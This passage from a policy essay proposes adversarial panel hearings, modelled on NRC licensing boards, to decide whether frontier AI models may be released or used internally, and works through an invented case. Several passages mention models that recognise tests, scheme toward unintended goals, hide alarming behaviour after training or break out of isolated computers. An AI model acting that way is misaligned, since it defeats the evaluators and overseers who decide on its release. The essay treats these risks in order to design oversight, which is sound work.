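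An advocate who must always argue for danger may exaggerate. The panel can discount some of this, as judges do with lawyers, but false alarms still do harm. The advocate should be able to concede weak points to save time, but should first give the panel written reasons, which would expose any concession made under pressure.

### How much access the advocate gets

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sorted outside access into three levels, based on their reading of the EU's Code of Practice and on what companies had publicly reported.

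| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including versions without refusals or filters, and read its reasoning | Its standing instructions, dangerous topics in its training, and brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on their own data and see how probable it finds each word | Also its settings, and how the developer ran its own tests | Large jumps in ability |
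| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Very large jumps, where release depends on the results |

Deeper access makes it easier to show that a capability is absent. Retraining can remove a model's refusals and bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Testers who can read the model's word probabilities can also calculate directly how often it would give a particular short answer. If it gives that answer 2 per cent of the time, testers who see only its answers need about 150 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

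Apollo Research (2026) gave another reason for looking inside the model: its internal workings might reveal that it has recognised a test when its answers don't.

A hearing decides whether a developer may release a model, so it calls for AL3 as Charnock and colleagues describe it. But when they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 on a closed commercial model. They considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers, so it is a sensible standard for the fuller procedure, and the panel could still order AL3. AL1 would be enough for the minimum version.

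Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since word probabilities can reveal a model's size, and access to its internal workings might let someone reconstruct part of it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a sentence, such as a clever training method. A developer can protect bulk secrets by keeping the work on its own computers and limiting how fast data can leave, but for short ones it has to rely on trust and confidentiality agreements.

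The advocate also has information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) pointed out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep their unused test questions private. A developer that saw them early could train its model to refuse them or get them wrong. The advocate could give the panel a sealed copy of each test before running it, and show the test to the developer afterwards.

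### Whether a contest suits a scientific question

Powell supported his doubts about adversarial hearings by citing *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about how Georgia let parents commit their children to state mental hospitals. Chief Justice Burger doubted that such a hearing would help with a medical question, and the Court did not require one. The same doubts could apply to AI, because judging whether a model can replace a leading virologist is more like making a diagnosis than determining who fired a gun.

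But *Parham* required an inquiry by a neutral fact-finder with the authority to refuse admission, and a staff doctor could fill that role. It therefore supports an informal hearing, but not a developer's right to judge its own model.

The NRC's boards offer a compromise between Powell's and Marshall's approaches. Experts submit their testimony in writing, then answer the judges' questions under oath, sometimes as a group. Opposing lawyers may cross-examine them only in certain circumstances. In an AI hearing, a judge who understands testing could ask how many of the developer's attempts had used the same instructions. This would expose a weak test as effectively as hostile cross-examination could, and witnesses would have less reason to become defensive.

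Unlike most courts, which can't rerun the events in dispute, a panel judging a model can also have testers run the model again with better instructions. The two sides don't have to settle the question by argument alone, because the panel can use their disagreement to decide which experiment to order next. Burger's doubts apply much less to this kind of hearing, though they remain strong for thresholds that depend mainly on expert opinion, such as CB-2.

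### Deadlines and the cost of delay

The NRC's boards are a poor model for speed. Their hearings often took years. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), called the process "formalistic, lengthy and costly" and said the parties sometimes fought at length over issues that made little difference to safety.

In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start soon after a board accepts an objection, while the staff are still reviewing the application. When the NRC proposed starting hearings earlier, its staff expected to save a year or more, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares details on proposed rules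 to streamline hearing timelines*. They also hoped to cut the evidence stage from nine months to four or five. Nobody knows yet whether the boards can meet this timetable.

Even six months would be far too long for a frontier model, which a developer may replace within that time. Thirty days is more realistic, but it leaves little time for testing. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. An advocate who first saw the model on the day of filing would have to rush the tests or delay the decision. The advocate should therefore get access during training, and the 30 days should begin only when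 the developer files its evidence.

Developers will object that even a month's delay helps their rivals. If every developer in a country faces the same hearing, none of them falls behind the others, but they could all fall behind foreign competitors. Suppose a month's delay does about a twelfth as much harm as wrongly withholding a harmless model for a year. If a wrongful release would do 99 times as much harm as that year of withholding, the hearings are worthwhile as long as at least one in about 1,200 prevents a wrongful release. If it would do only three times as much harm, at least one hearing in 36 would have to prevent one. The case for automatic hearings therefore depends on how bad the worst outcomes could be, and someone who thinks the danger is modest can reasonably oppose such hearings.

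If the panel misses its deadline, the restrictions on the model should stay in place, and the developer should be able to ask a court to order the panel to decide.

### Reasons, appeals and reopening

NRC boards write detailed decisions, which the losing side can appeal to the Commission and then to the federal courts. An AI panel should likewise explain which evidence it accepted, what probability it reached and why it rejected the other side's main argument. As *Madison* illustrated, a court can do little with a conclusion given without reasons. Some of the reasons would have to stay secret, but the public version should include everything that wouldn't help an attacker or a competitor.

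Both sides need a right of appeal. The outside advocates in the surveillance court can't appeal on their own, so a judge's mistake in the government's favour may go uncorrected. If the advocate in an AI case could appeal, the developer would also need to wait briefly before publishing the model's weights, because nobody could recall them after a successful appeal.

A clearance should cover only the model and tools that the panel examined. The UK AI Security Institute suggested testing a model again when developers retrain it for a particular field, connect it to new tools or give it a longer memory for text. It also listed outside developments as reasons to retest, such as new software that lets existing models do more. To avoid a hearing over every small update, the developer could notify the advocate of each change, and the panel would reopen the case only if the advocate showed that the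 change might matter.

UK AISI also thought that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe. That is a good reason to limit the panel to deciding whether the evidence met the standard for one threshold on one date, not whether the model is safe in general.

### An invented case, from filing to decision

Suppose a developer named Northlight wants to release a model more capable than any the panel has cleared. A model crosses the threshold if it can give substantial help to a science graduate trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The legislature has set the consequences in advance. Northlight may release the model freely if the probability that it has crossed the threshold is below 1 per cent, and with strong safeguards if it is between 1 and 9 per cent. Above 9 per cent, the panel must block the release.

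On day 1, Northlight files evidence that a version of the model without refusals failed in all 40 attempts to plan the production of a harmless virus, which stands in for a dangerous one.

The advocate, who has had AL2 access since late in training, replies on day 5 that the model refused the task in six of the 40 attempts, even without its usual refusal training, so those six don't measure its ability. The advocate adds that all 40 attempts used the same instructions and no search tools, though Northlight's own records show that better instructions had nearly doubled the model's score on a chemistry test.

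The panel questions both sides' experts on day 8. Northlight's lead tester explains that the instructions came from an older model's test, and admits that nobody adapted them. The next day, the panel draws a team by lot from an approved list and orders it to run a second test. It also tells Northlight to train 40 hidden, harmless skills into copies of the model, so that the panel can count how many each method misses.

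The results arrive on day 24. Northlight's original method brought out 20 of the 40 hidden skills, and the second team brought out 15 of the other 20. The second team also retrained the model, gave it search tools and let it work for much longer on the virus task, but the model failed in all 60 attempts.

The two sides disagree about how likely the model was to be dangerous, before any test. Northlight says 5 per cent, the advocate says 40, and the panel settles on 20 after looking at how quickly earlier models improved. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. The original method would miss half of these, or 100, and the second team would miss a quarter of those, or 25. The 800 harmless models would all pass. So 25 of the 825 models that pass both tests, or about 3 per cent, would be dangerous.

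On day 30, after a short hearing on the new results, the panel allows Northlight to release the model with conditions. The company must run it as a service, keep the weights secure and filter biology questions from unvetted users. The 9 per cent line depends on these safeguards preventing nine-tenths of the harm, so the advocate's team has spent two weeks attacking the filters. They found one weakness, which Northlight must repair before release.

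The panel would probably have blocked the model if it had succeeded a few times on the virus task. The panel could have cleared the model without conditions only if a second test had missed no more than about 8 per cent of what the first test missed.

The weakest figure is the panel's starting probability of 20 per cent. Starting from Northlight's 5 per cent would have given a final probability of about 0.7 per cent, and the company could have released the model freely. Starting from the advocate's 40 per cent would have given about 7.7 per cent, and the conditions would have stayed. The panel must therefore explain its starting point with particular care. The hidden skills are also an imperfect guide, since real abilities may be harder to find than planted ones. With only 20 hidden skills, the second team's miss rate could be anywhere between about 9 and 49 per cent, but the final probability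 stays between 1.1 and 5.8 per cent across that range, so the decision would be the same.

Northlight could have done worse under the minimum version of the procedure. If an officer working only from the papers had judged that the original test missed half of all dangerous models, the probability that Northlight's model was dangerous would have been 100 in 900, or about 11 per cent. The officer would then have blocked the release. The company was able to sell its model because the advocate's attack prompted an extra test.

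Thirty days was enough here because computers could run the tests. A trial in which novices work in a real laboratory takes far longer, so the developer would have to start it during training.

### Why a hearing at release may come too late

Northlight's hearing took place just before release, when the company's own staff might already have been using the model for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the danger arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on both the model and the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm".

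METR had made a similar case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer, but an AI model can be stolen or harm outsiders before it has any customers. Apollo Research has also warned that companies may keep their most advanced systems for internal use, perhaps permanently, to speed up their own research. A procedure that starts only at release would never examine a model that is never released.

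Apollo proposes that outsiders review the training itself. They could test snapshots of the model, inspect the data and practice tasks that shaped it, and examine how the developer responded to warning signs. This matters because a developer that sees alarming behaviour may train the model until the behaviour no longer shows, without removing its cause. Apollo expects these reviews to run alongside training without delaying it, but it plans to carry them out itself and so has an interest in the proposal.

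The argument is strongest for models that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It is weaker for biological thresholds, because a model that could help a novice make a weapon does little harm while its weights are secure and only the developer's staff can use it. For hacking and automated research, internal use can be the most dangerous stage.

The fuller procedure should therefore require a hearing on those two thresholds before a developer gives a model wide access to the developer's own systems. The developer has to run the model to find out what it can do, so testing on isolated computers would need no permission. To avoid stopping research for a month at a time, the panel could issue a provisional finding within ten days, based on the latest snapshot of the model, and hold the full hearing later. Even a ten-day wait would slow a developer down when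 it is most productive, and an isolated computer may not contain a model that is good at breaking out. But if the procedure covered only release, a developer could avoid it by using its most dangerous model only internally.

### How a panel could lose its independence

Developers could capture a panel by hiring its members afterwards or by supplying most of its experts. Governments can influence a panel more directly, for example by narrowing what it reviews. The NRC has long had an independent expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress created to advise on reactor hazards. In November 2026 the NRC limited the committee's reviews to new designs and other issues that matter for safety, partly to meet the licensing deadlines in an order from President Trump, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear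 Licensing* (2026).

The committee's chairman supported the change, and it may be a sensible use of scarce experts. But whoever decides which issues are new or important now also decides what the committee reviews. An official could limit an AI panel's reviews in the same way if allowed to declare a model too similar to the last one to need a hearing. Congress should specify in the law what triggers a hearing, and the advocate should be able to challenge a decision not to hold one.

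Appointments matter as much as the trigger. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Members of an AI panel could lose their jobs in the same way if they answered to the president. Judges on the surveillance court are better protected, because the Chief Justice selects them from federal judges who already hold their posts for life. Congress could have a federal judge preside over each AI panel and draw the two scientists by lot from a list that the courts maintain. The judge would know less about AI than a specialist official, but the scientists could supply that knowledge. Neither the developer nor the White House could choose who heard a particular case.
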